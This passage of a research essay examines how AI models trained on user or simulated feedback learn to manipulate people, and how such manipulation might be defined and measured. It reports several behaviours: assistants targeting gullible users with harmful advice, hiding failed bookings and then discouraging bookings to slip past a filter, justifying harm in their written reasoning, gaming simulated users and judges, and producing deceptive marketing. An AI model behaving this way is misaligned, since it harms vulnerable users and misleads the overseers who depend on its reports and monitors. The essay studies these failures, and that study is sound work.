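Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, played most of the users. The researchers asked it to rate each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They had first asked models to give a thumbs up or down directly, but the models did not follow instructions to do so only rarely.

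The assistant began as another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. The KTO algorithm made replies from thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies from thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Before this training, the assistant behaved acceptably except in some conversations about risky actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model developed the same problems.

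### Two users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for bookings, since users can't see the tool fail, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, calling users "gameable" if the assistant could win good ratings from them by harmful means. Another language model wrote the users' backgrounds, with instructions to make gameable users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent.

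Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behavior earns the highest possible reward because each group gets the replies it rates best. The assistant scored about the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

The assistant learned to target gameable users even when their backgrounds didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, half the users were gameable and the only clue was their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to target users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the background mentioned gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it careful with gullible people. In another variation, the two groups had identical backgrounds, and the assistant had to infer the type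 of user from a short conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

An AI shop assistant that earns reward for sales could learn that customers who mention worrying about money buy more when rushed. It would then rush those customers more than others, even though nobody at the shop had written a rule to do so.

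### Filters and extra safety training

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed examples from standard safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. It also improved the assistant's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was solved.

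The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most harmful conversations, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

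In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though it had access to the tool's error messages and instructions to watch for hidden errors. Neither the remark about the weather nor the one about screen prices that worried Daniel contains a false statement, so a filter that judges the text of a reply has trouble with both.

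Checking the assistant's written reasoning for bad intentions would not have helped much either. When the researchers told a trained therapy assistant to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

### What invented users can show

Williams and colleagues chose how many simulated users were gameable, what those users rewarded and which clues identified them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that if some users rate harmful replies highly, and something in the conversation identifies them, ordinary training on ratings can teach an assistant to find and exploit them. It cannot show how many real people rate chatbots this way or how easily an assistant could recognise them. The researchers say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge,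 not to estimate how often it does.

They did not test real users, which would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, possibly unethical. Instead, they cite a study from the same period in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. They expect users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the rater but can learn a lot about a user.

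The experiment also measures ratings, not changes in the user. In the therapy and political settings, the assistant replied only once, and nobody measured the user's beliefs before or after. An assistant that agrees with an extreme opinion may earn a thumbs up without changing the user's mind. Williams and colleagues call the behavior they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. Their results are therefore better evidence that ratings reward harmful replies than that those replies change people.

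A later study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), did check part of its results on people. It trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas who chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the version the majority preferred. One training method also taught the models to predict what the audience thought of each version.

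Training on these choices usually made the texts less honest. Across five kinds of problem, including product misrepresentation and disinformation, rates rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent rise in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent increased sales by 5.9 percentage points.

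El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from that trained version of Llama and one from the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. The simulated customers had preferred it in 55.9 percent. The match is very close, but it is for a single average, and the human figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

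The extra sales probably had little to do with deception. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, far too little to explain a gain of 6 points. The simulated customers were mostly rewarding something else that people also like, perhaps livelier writing. A shop could reasonably conclude that training on simulated customers increases sales to real ones, but not that the real customers were misled.

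### A penalty for false beliefs

Carroll and colleagues penalized a recommender by comparing a user's preferences with those the user would have had under a safer recommender. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained a conversational system with a penalty based on false beliefs. The naive listener in their formalism infers nothing from silence, whereas a real buyer might suspect there is no garage if the seller never mentions one.

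The penalty uses belief misalignment, which compares how far the listener is from the truth at the end of the conversation with how far it was at the start:

$$R_{\text{misalignment}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^{n} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{0} \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of true facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false, $b^0$ and $b^n$ are the lists of the listener's beliefs before the conversation and after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a house has a garage but is neither large nor quiet, so the true features (large, garage, quiet) are (0, 1, 0). The buyer begins undecided, with beliefs of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is 1.5 from the truth. After four messages the beliefs are (0.9, 0.5, 0.8), which is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.2 from the truth. The score is (2.2 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.175.

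The score is positive when the conversation leads the buyer away from the truth and negative when it informs them. In one example from the study, an honest seller scores −0.667 over three messages by correcting a buyer who began with two false beliefs. A seller who leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged scores 0, even if those beliefs are false.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B as the seller in the house-showing task, using about 9,700 pairs of dialogues, and tested it on others. The table shows some of the versions they compared. Both columns are averages, and they rescaled belief misalignment to run from 0 to 1.

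| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama Instruct model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The seller trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, had 77.6 percent less belief misalignment than the Instruct model, the result Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise. Its task reward was about a quarter lower (0.40 against 0.53), though they describe the loss as insignificant. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the version trained with KTO for the task alone also fell to 0.40. Imitating filtered dialogues halved the misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

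The best result came from a run that left the task out of the reward. A shop would want to subtract the penalty from the reward for sales. That is closer to the combined version, which reduced misalignment by only about 40 percent.

The percentages also depend on the rescaling. In the house task, raw scores generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers mapped these evenly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that changed nothing would score about 0.67. Even the Instruct model's average of 0.49 would then mean that buyers ended up closer to the truth, and training would have made an informative seller more informative. The improvement would still be real, but it would be wrong to call it "77.6 percent less deception".

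### Whose beliefs the penalty measures

The beliefs in the formula are a language model's estimates. An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows how unreliable these estimates can be. A charity worker talks mostly about a community kitchen planned in Kenya, and the donor decides to give $1.50. The conversation scores 0.25, which they attribute to the worker's silence about the charity's weaknesses. They mention the donor's false belief that the charity has already helped 100 children.

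But the model's estimates include that belief before the worker has written anything, so it cannot have raised the score. Two other estimates changed. The donor supposedly came to believe that the charity was new and spent a lot on administration, which is false in this example and unflattering to the charity. The donor also supposedly stopped believing that the kitchen was the charity's next project, even though the conversation was about the kitchen. The score matches the researchers' reading of the dialogue, but the changes behind it don't support that reading.

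Belief misalignment agrees well with outsiders' judgements of how deceptive a speaker seems. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5, and the correlation with their ratings was 0.788. An older measure that adds up all changes of belief reached 0.738, but with so few dialogues the difference could be chance. No human buyer or donor reported what they believed, so the correlation does not show that the estimated beliefs match those of real listeners.

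The measure also excludes some manipulation by design. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully mentions a house's many bathrooms to a buyer who needs many bedrooms. The buyer may assume that the house also has many bedrooms and visit it for nothing. The researchers left such links between facts out of their tasks because human raters would find them hard to judge. They also acknowledge that their measures may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity.

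Because the formula sums over facts, a useful change in one belief can outweigh a harmful change in another. Suppose the list for the warranty has two true facts, that screens are expensive and that most customers never break one. Before the assistant's remark, Daniel believes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, a distance of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Afterwards he believes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, a distance of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. The remark scores −0.3, so training would encourage it, although Daniel is now less sure that most customers never break a screen, which is the fact that should decide his purchase.

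### The warranty with a penalty

A penalty on the induced shift would avoid this problem if the designer had a good baseline and an accurate simulated customer. Suppose the shop's assistant can inform the customer, put pressure on them or say little. Per conversation, informing earns the shop 1.0, pressure earns 1.5 and saying little earns 0.5. The unwanted shifts in real customers are 0.02, 0.20 and 0. The shop subtracts four times the shift from the earnings:

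$$\text{score} = \text{earnings} - 4 \times \text{shift}$$

| Approach | Score with the real shifts | Score if pressure registers as only 0.08 | Score if the simulated user registers 0.20, 0.30 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | 1.0 − 0.08 = **0.92** | 0.92 | 1.0 − 0.80 = 0.20 |
| Pressure | 1.5 − 0.80 = 0.70 | 1.5 − 0.32 = **1.18** | 1.5 − 1.20 = 0.30 |
| Saying little | **0.50** → 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

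If the simulated customer's shifts match the real ones, informing scores highest. If the simulated customer hardly reacts to pressure, as a simulated Daniel who calmly works out the odds might not, then pressure scores highest and the penalty has failed. If the simulated customer is easily swayed by everything, the highest-scoring policy is to say little, which protects Daniel but keeps Ruth from learning the price of a new screen.

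The shop could try to correct these errors by changing the weight. With the real shifts, informing scores highest at any weight between about 2.8 and 25. In the second case, a weight above 8.3 would make informing score highest again. In the third case, no weight works, because informing beats pressure only above 5 and beats saying little only below 2.5. The simulated customer there responds too similarly to information and pressure, and multiplying both responses by the same number cannot correct that.

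An error that affects every message equally is much less serious. At a weight of 4, informing is still the assistant's best choice if the simulated customer multiplies all shifts by anything from 0.7 to 6. The 3.5-fold exaggeration that Doudkin and colleagues found for climate policy would not change that, but the 16-fold exaggeration they found for intentions would make the assistant say little.

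### How training finds the errors

So far the simulated customer's errors have stayed the same, and the assistant has had only three options. In training, the assistant produces thousands of messages and keeps whatever scores best. This tends to select the messages that the simulated customer misjudges most in the assistant's favour. The result is simulator exploitation, in which the trained system scores well by exploiting flaws in the simulated user that real people do not share.

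It can happen even if the simulated customer is right on average. Suppose every pressuring message really moves Daniel by 0.20, but the simulated Daniel's shift is off by a different fixed amount for each wording, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the assistant tries 20 wordings, the smallest simulated shift will typically be about 0.11. The wording that produces it scores 1.5 − 0.44 = 1.06, which beats an informing message with no simulated shift. With 1,000 wordings, the smallest shift is about 0.04 and the score is 1.34. A developer who had checked only the simulated customer's average before training would have missed this problem.

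Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test on people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a chatbot model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, much like UserLM-8b. Two other language models scored how well each conversation served the user's goal, and the assistant learned from those scores.

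Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score in conversations with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people work on a piece of writing for at least five turns, choosing at each turn between replies from two assistants. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time, which is about chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3 percent of the time.

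The experiment was about helpfulness in writing tasks and used no penalty. Training with the role-playing simulator was wasted but did no visible harm. The same failure would be more dangerous with a manipulation penalty, because the shop would take the rising score as evidence that its assistant had stopped manipulating people when its behavior had not really improved.

The problem has appeared in more than one laboratory. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains assistants on generated tasks, calls it "user-simulator hacking". The paper compares the same simulated user at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. With the nearly deterministic user, the training reward looked excellent, but performance with other simulated users got worse. With the more varied user, the assistant kept its performance. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes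 another way the problem arises, in which simulated users agree with the assistant's mistakes and the assistant learns to seek their approval instead of completing the task. An assistant could similarly exploit the plain simulated users that gave in to a persuader who only repeated its claim.

Simulator exploitation differs from the manipulation Williams and colleagues demonstrated, though the two look alike during training. An assistant that learns to exploit a weakness in a simulated user has learned to manipulate real people only if they share that weakness. Otherwise, its tactic works only in simulation. The reward rises in either case, so a developer cannot tell from the training record which has happened.

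### Safeguards

The most direct remedy is a more realistic simulated user. In Suh and colleagues' automated tests, starting from real opening messages and adding personas helped the role-playing model produce better assistants, but they were still not as good as those from the model trained on human messages. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, while using a larger model trained on human messages raised the share of comparisons in which the resulting assistant beat the untrained one from 68.4 percent with the medium-sized version to 75.0 percent. Training the simulated user on data from real people seems to matter more than using a more capable model.

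*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* similarly proposes training the simulated user itself to behave more like real users. Simulated users still differ considerably from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated users in a customer-service benchmark with 451 people and compared 31 simulators with them. On an index of similarity to real users from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7.

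A simulated user that is realistic at the start of training may not stay realistic, because the assistant changes and begins to write messages unlike those in the human data. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulated user as the assistant changes, using simulated users that estimate their own uncertainty, and running short simulations that start from real conversations so that errors have less time to build up. A shop could apply the second idea by penalizing the assistant more for messages whose effects the simulated customer cannot predict. That would discourage unusual sales tactics, but also unusual explanations that might have helped Ruth.

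Another check is to test an assistant with a simulated user it did not train with. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did markedly worse with the WildChat simulator, while the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator did well with all of them. The test ranked the assistants correctly but overstated their improvement. With the WildChat simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing model scored 72.9 and the untrained one 60.9, but people did not notice the gain. The same two judges scored the training and the test, so the assistant may have learned to please the judges as well as the simulated user. A shop that changes the simulated customer for a test should therefore also change the model that estimates the customer's beliefs.

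The shop could also calculate the penalty from several simulated customers, using the largest shift among them. A manipulative message would then avoid the penalty only if all of them underestimated its effect. This protects against the second case in the warranty example but makes the third more likely, since one simulated customer that overreacts is enough to penalize honest information. The protection is weaker if the simulated customers share their errors, and Chen and colleagues found that language models agree with each other about what is persuasive more than they agree with people.

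Checks on real people are the only way to find errors that all the simulated users share. A shop could keep some human conversations out of training and compare the shifts in them with those in simulated conversations, before and after training. Akbulut and colleagues show that tests on real people are practical. They attached real stakes to some of the choices to measure what people did as well as what they believed, and Google had already published some of the results alongside its Gemini 3 Pro model.

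Such a check can measure an average shift with a reasonable number of people, but it would probably miss the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. If 2 percent of customers moved by 0.50 and the rest did not move, the average shift would be 0.01. If beliefs vary between people as much as they did in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the shop would need nearly 4,000 people in each condition to distinguish that average from chance. It would do better to look at the customers who moved furthest or to recruit people it expects to be vulnerable, though recruiting them raises ethical problems.

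Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. They can stop training when scores with unfamiliar simulated users begin to fall, or penalise the assistant for moving far from its original behaviour. El and Zou mention research in which such a penalty reduced harmful behaviour but also made the models perform worse. Stopping early is easy and helps with errors that the assistant would find only after long training, like the rare wordings that the simulated Daniel misjudges. It is less useful when the reward directly favours a harmful reply. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the assistant began encouraging its users' worst habits after only a few rounds of training.

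## Whether a definition can rest on a simulated user

Developers can use a simulated customer to train a shop's assistant, to measure manipulation that they have defined in some other way, or to define manipulation by the simulated customer's reactions. An error in the simulation means something different in each case, and a simulated customer that is too unreliable for training might still be good enough for another use.

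### Defining, measuring and training

A definition of manipulation can use a simulated user as its standard, much as the kilogram was defined until 2019 as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Nobody could discover that the cylinder was too heavy, because its mass was the standard. Suppose a shop's rules state that an assistant manipulates if it leaves a particular simulation of a customer, Daniel, more than 0.10 keener on the warranty than a neutral conversation would. The simulation then cannot overreact or underreact, because the rules define manipulation by its reaction.

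When a simulated user is used to measure manipulation, the definition comes from elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues, for example, ask whether a person's response results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. The simulated user helps to estimate whether that has happened, and the estimate can be wrong.

How accurate a simulated user must be depends on the question. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores simulated participants separately on the direction of an effect and on its size. A shop that wants to know which of two assistants puts more pressure on customers only needs simulated users that get the direction of the difference right. If the shop wants to show that an assistant's influence stays below a fixed limit, they must also get the size right.

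In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) accept simulated participants for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiments to run on people, but not as a substitute for people in confirming a hypothesis, because a match in earlier studies does not guarantee a match in the next one. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulated user with that fault would often appear to be influenced where a person would not be.

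*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses simulated users to measure how chatbots respond to pressure. Ten of the project's own experts rated the realism of the simulated users in 86 conversations at 3.07 out of 4 on average. The rating shows that the conversations look plausible, which is weaker evidence of realism than a comparison with real users' reactions.

A simulated user that ranks today's assistants correctly can still fail as a source of reward, because the assistant keeps changing during training.

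### Replacing the simulator

If a definition of manipulation relies on a simulated user, replacing that user can change the verdict on the same assistant. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o as the assistant on 115 retail tasks from a customer-service benchmark and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o completed 67.0 percent of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

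*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found similar differences in whether users dispute what an assistant says, which is closer to manipulation than task completion is. Huang took real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Language models then wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether that message disputed what the assistant had said.

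| Author of the next message | Disputed a challenge (%) | Disputed an endorsement (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

Suppose that, under a shop's rules, agreeing with customers is manipulative if it lowers their resistance. An assistant that flattered its customers would pass if Luna simulated the customer and fail if Opus did. The exact figures deserve some caution because Huang is the sole author, no human labelled the messages under the study's own rules, and the Claude models wrote replies for only about 200 conversations.

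Permanently tying the definition to one model and one prompt doesn't work with commercial models, because the provider can retire them. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic had already retired it. A shop could keep a copy of an open model forever, but it would still have to explain why that model's reactions should decide whether its assistant manipulates people.

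A better reply is that every formalism must assume some user model. The recommender formalism assumes a formula for how people choose, and a different formula would yield different preferences and a different penalty. A simulated user can at least be tested by comparing its replies with those of real people, as in Huang's table.

This reply is sound, but it means the simulated user no longer defines manipulation. A designer who prefers Sol to Luna because Sol's reactions are closer to people's is using people as the standard and the simulated user only to estimate what people do.

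A simulated user is easier to justify as an instrument for measuring manipulation than as the standard that defines it, because human data can correct an instrument. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. In its simplest form, a shop might find that 5,000 simulated customers value the warranty at 0.62 on average after the sales talk. It also has data from 200 real customers, who average 0.48, while simulated versions of the same 200 average 0.60. The simulation is 0.12 too high for these customers, so the corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50. If the 200 are a fair sample, the corrected estimate is right on average even with a poor simulator, though a poor simulator adds little precision to the human data. This correction isn't possible if the simulated customer's reaction defines manipulation, because there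 is then no separate standard to correct it towards.

### Blind spots in common

The simulated user and the assistant are usually both language models, often with similar training. If the assistant treats a phrase that frightens people as harmless, the simulated user may do the same.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) confirms that models told to play users slip back into the assistant's role. Using a simulated user from another company only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap most between models with the same developer or architecture, but also overlap between accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase.

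A panel of simulated users doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement within a panel of language-model judges can expose the errors of some members but cannot rank errors that all of them endorse. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six simulators from four model families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real survey results. The simulators shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors.

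Part of the shared error may matter less for manipulation than it seems, because an induced shift is a comparison, and errors common to both sides of a comparison cancel. About 65 percent of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Similarly, if every simulated Daniel overrates warranties by 0.1 whichever assistant he talks to, subtracting the baseline removes the error. But an underreaction to pressure occurs only in the conversation that contains the pressure, so subtraction doesn't remove it. Even in the surveys, the average error fell only from 0.199 for single countries to 0.166 for comparisons.

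The best reply is again to use human data. Zerhoudi estimated the common error on each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, while corrections taken from unrelated questions raised it to 0.246. Human answers can therefore reveal errors that agreement among the models hides. However, the correction needed real answers to the same questions, and nobody in the study tried to persuade anyone. A shop would need real customers' reactions to sales talk much like its own.

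### An average customer and a frightened one

Suppose a remark about broken screens leaves 95 of 100 customers unmoved but badly frightens the other five. A simulated user that represents the average customer would hardly react, so the remark would not count as manipulation under a definition based on that simulated user.

Seshadri and colleagues found that one generic simulated customer is a poor stand-in for particular groups. They removed cues about identity from the simulated customer's instructions and compared its results with those of Americans who speak different dialects. The assistant succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group, with an average gap between simulated and real success rates, measured at each level of task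 difficulty, of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first.

The natural reply is to simulate a population instead of an average user. The definition can then apply to each simulated person, so the effect on five frightened customers counts even if the average barely changes. This answers the objection in principle, but the simulated people must react as the real people they represent would, as well as match the population's makeup.

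Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested this on 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulated customer received the real conversation so far and wrote the next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated customers scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones in conversations that ended in a purchase and 0.40 points higher in the others. After a sales pitch, 75 percent of the simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45 percent of the real ones.

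Part of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator. The simulator has no information about who will eventually pay, whereas a customer's real message is an early sign of it. Customers who are about to leave write "not now" more often than one could predict from the conversation so far. A simulator that was right on average would therefore look too keen compared with them and too reluctant compared with the buyers. Chen's simulator was too keen compared with both groups, so it had a real fault that this effect can't explain.

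Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the overall error to about a fifth, but the contrast between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the fault goes deeper than the prompt. A well-calibrated simulator that cannot see the future would also produce roughly this result. If that is the explanation, the problem for a definition is that the simulator lacks information. A transcript and a short profile may be enough to simulate a realistic population of customers but not to determine which of those customers matches Daniel.

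### What a perfect copy of Daniel would leave out

Even if all these problems were solved and the simulated Daniel reacted exactly as the real one does, the simulation would only predict influence. A definition of manipulation also needs a criterion for which influence is illegitimate. The simulation shows an induced shift of 0.20 for Daniel, but it could show the same shift for Ruth, who had good reason to change her mind.

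One option is to call every intentional influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues discuss such proposals and object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, often in ways they want. Another option is to list the parts of a person, such as moods, that the system should have no incentive to change. Some researchers call these the "delicate state". The shop could list Daniel's worry but not his knowledge of repair prices. A faithful simulated user would then be enough to apply the rule. But Ruth's worry about breakage is reasonable, and somebody still has to decide what goes on the list. Carroll and colleagues expect such decisions to be politically fraught in realistic cases.

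The definition can instead use an idealised user model alongside the faithful one, as some of the recommender formalisms do. Influence then counts as manipulation if it moves the faithful model of Daniel but not the idealised one, which is better informed and calmer. By this test, Ruth's change of mind does not count as a result of manipulation.

A language model may seem like a natural stand-in for the calmer Daniel, since it has information about screen prices and often chooses more rationally than people do. Huang's results give the idea some support, because Luna's tendency to dispute the assistant depended mainly on whether another model judged the assistant's position correct.

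| | Real users (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a challenge judged correct | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Disputed a challenge judged incorrect | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Disputed an endorsement judged correct | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Disputed an endorsement judged incorrect | 12.2 | 58.1 |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant endorsed part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Luna's reply imitates the user poorly but is close to what a better-informed version of the user might write.

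The claim still needs an argument, and it faces three difficulties. First, the judge came from the same family of models as Luna, so "incorrect" partly means incorrect by that family's standards, and any error the family shares would become part of the ideal. Second, a model that has the facts may still be open to influence, since some language models give way to repetition and appeals to authority. Third, the ideal Daniel has to keep the real Daniel's values. A model that rejects the warranty because the odds are poor ignores the possibility that Daniel, fully informed, would still pay 120 euros to stop worrying.

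Testing a simulated user against behaviour helped answer the other objections, but it helps less here because nobody can observe an ideal Daniel. A shop could come closer by giving some real customers the breakage rates and a week to think, then comparing their decisions with those of the idealised model. This would test the model's predictions about informed people, but it would not show that a week and a table of breakage rates are the right ideal.

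### Google DeepMind's trials with people

If a simulated user can't supply the definition, researchers can count a model's attempts at manipulation or measure the model's effect on people. The evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind does both. Its nine studies cover three topics in three countries, with 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

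Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies they judged a proposal, such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that argued for one side. Half of the chat groups talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues, and the other half to a model given only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

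Afterwards participants gave their view again and were given choices that appeared to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up some of their bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained the deception at the end.

The table gives the share of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts. A view counts as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

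| Outcome | Cards (%) | Chat, hidden goal only (%) | Chat, told to use cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: gave money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
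| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The chats had their largest effect in finance. In policy, they changed more minds and got more petition signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the model without instructions to use cues did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views, and neither chat condition led significantly more people to act.

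Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how well it succeeds. The policy studies support this most directly, since the extra cues there made no significant difference to any outcome. But with the instruction that elicited those cues, significantly more people strengthened their views in finance, and in health more people strengthened their views and more switched sides. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated their language-model grader, so nobody knows whether cues explain those effects. The two instructions also differed in more than the cues, since only one told the model not to deceive.

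### Simulated participants for counting attempts

Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which a language model played the participant. They wrote four personas by combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance. For example, they instructed the persona with low expertise and low resistance to tend to accept the assistant's advice. They used these conversations only to count cues, not to measure changes in belief.

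Simulated users are useful for counting manipulation attempts. They provide many more conversations than a trial with human participants can, and the researchers could prompt the tested model to behave worse than they would have allowed with real people. Simulated users are less suited to measuring whether those attempts succeed. The researchers hold that an attempt succeeds only if a person actually changes their mind, and they note that any test using simulated users is limited by how realistic the simulation is. Asking a persona instructed to accept advice whether it had changed its mind would mostly measure the effect of its instructions.

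| Model's instructions | Replies with cues, real participants (%) | Replies with cues, simulated participants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and manipulative cues | 30.3 | 64.5 |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8 | 22.3 |
| Help the participant decide | – | 1.9 |

The simulated conversations rank the two instructions correctly, but their rates are more than double those with real participants. The likely cause is that real and simulated participants converse differently, though more aggressive prompts may also have contributed, if the researchers used their freedom to write them.

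A simulated user that only reads real conversations cannot change what the assistant writes. *PRISM-X* (2026) tried two arrangements, with GPT-4o simulating real participants. In the first, the simulated user ranked the transcripts of four conversations that the person had held. In the second, it held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them. A shop could use the first arrangement to estimate how a sales pitch affects its customers.

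### What cue counts and human trials miss

Counting cues doesn't require a model of the user during the count, so it is easy to do and repeat. But it misses manipulation that uses none of the cues on the list. Google DeepMind lists eight, including false urgency and appeals to fear, which it defines as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. The warranty assistant exaggerated nothing, and the shop really does sell the warranty only at checkout, so the assistant's conversation with Daniel would probably score zero.

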